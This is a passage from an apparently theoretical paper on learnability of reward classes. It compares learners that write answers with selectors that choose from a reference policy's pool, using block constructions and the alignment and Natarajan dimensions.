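The proof divides the prompts into blocks numbered 1, 2, 3, ..., with j + 2 possible answers to each prompt in block j. For each block j, it defines a class 𝓡_j of rewards that reject exactly one answer to each prompt in the block and accept every answer to all other prompts. The rejected answer is 1 on all but finitely many prompts in the block, and these exceptions can be anywhere in it. No 𝓡_j is learnable, because the rejected answer on a new prompt could be any of the j + 2, so the learner cannot in general reduce its error below 1/(j + 2).

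Any class formed by combining finitely many rewards from each 𝓡_j is learnable. In blocks with more than 1/ε possible answers, a random answer is wrong with probability below ε. Only finitely many blocks remain, and the chosen rewards have only finitely many exceptional prompts there. The learner can learn how to answer those prompts from examples and avoid answering 1 on the other prompts in these blocks.

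If a dimension with finite witnesses were finite exactly for the learnable classes, it would be infinite for every 𝓡_j. We could then choose from each 𝓡_j a finite set of rewards with dimension at least j. Combining these sets would give a class that has infinite dimension but is still learnable, which is a contradiction.

It remains open whether a family of dimensions, one for each level of accuracy, could work when acceptable sets are finite but have no common size limit.

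### Choosing from a pool instead of writing an answer

The alignment dimension determines exactly which classes a selector can learn, even though it has finite witnesses and needs no limit on ℓ. This is consistent with the impossibility result because that result concerns a different task from the selector's.

A selector can return only responses that the reference policy produces. In the block example, the policy may produce just two responses to each prompt, one acceptable and one not, with equal probability. A random choice between them is wrong half the time, no matter how many other responses the block allows. The argument that made the combined class learnable therefore fails for a selector. If the rewards chosen from each 𝓡_j shatter at least j triples, the combined class has infinite alignment dimension, and no selector can learn it, by the theorem of Hanneke, Wang and Xu.

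The three-answer class is also learnable without a pool but not with one. If the true reward accepts 1 but the reference policy gives only 2 and 3, the selector has to guess between them, as in the earlier example where every acceptable set is {1, 2} or {1, 3}.

With infinitely many possible answers, a pool of candidates can also make an unlearnable problem learnable. Under the coverage assumption, the selector only has to choose well among a moderate number of candidates. If every prompt has exactly one acceptable answer, the alignment dimension equals the Natarajan dimension, and a class with finite Natarajan dimension can still be impossible to learn without a pool.

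When the number of possible answers is finite, any class that a selector can learn is also learnable from full sets without a pool. If the possible acceptable sets for a prompt have no common answer, two of those sets must each contain an answer that the other lacks. The alignment dimension counts such pairs of answers, so it is never smaller than the generalized Natarajan dimension.

Neither theory accounts for the computation needed to find an answer. In both, a learner that knows the true reward can write an acceptable answer at once, because it can search every possible text. For a hard theorem, that search is most of the work, and in practice, when the learner chooses from a pool of candidates, the search is left to the reference policy that generates them.
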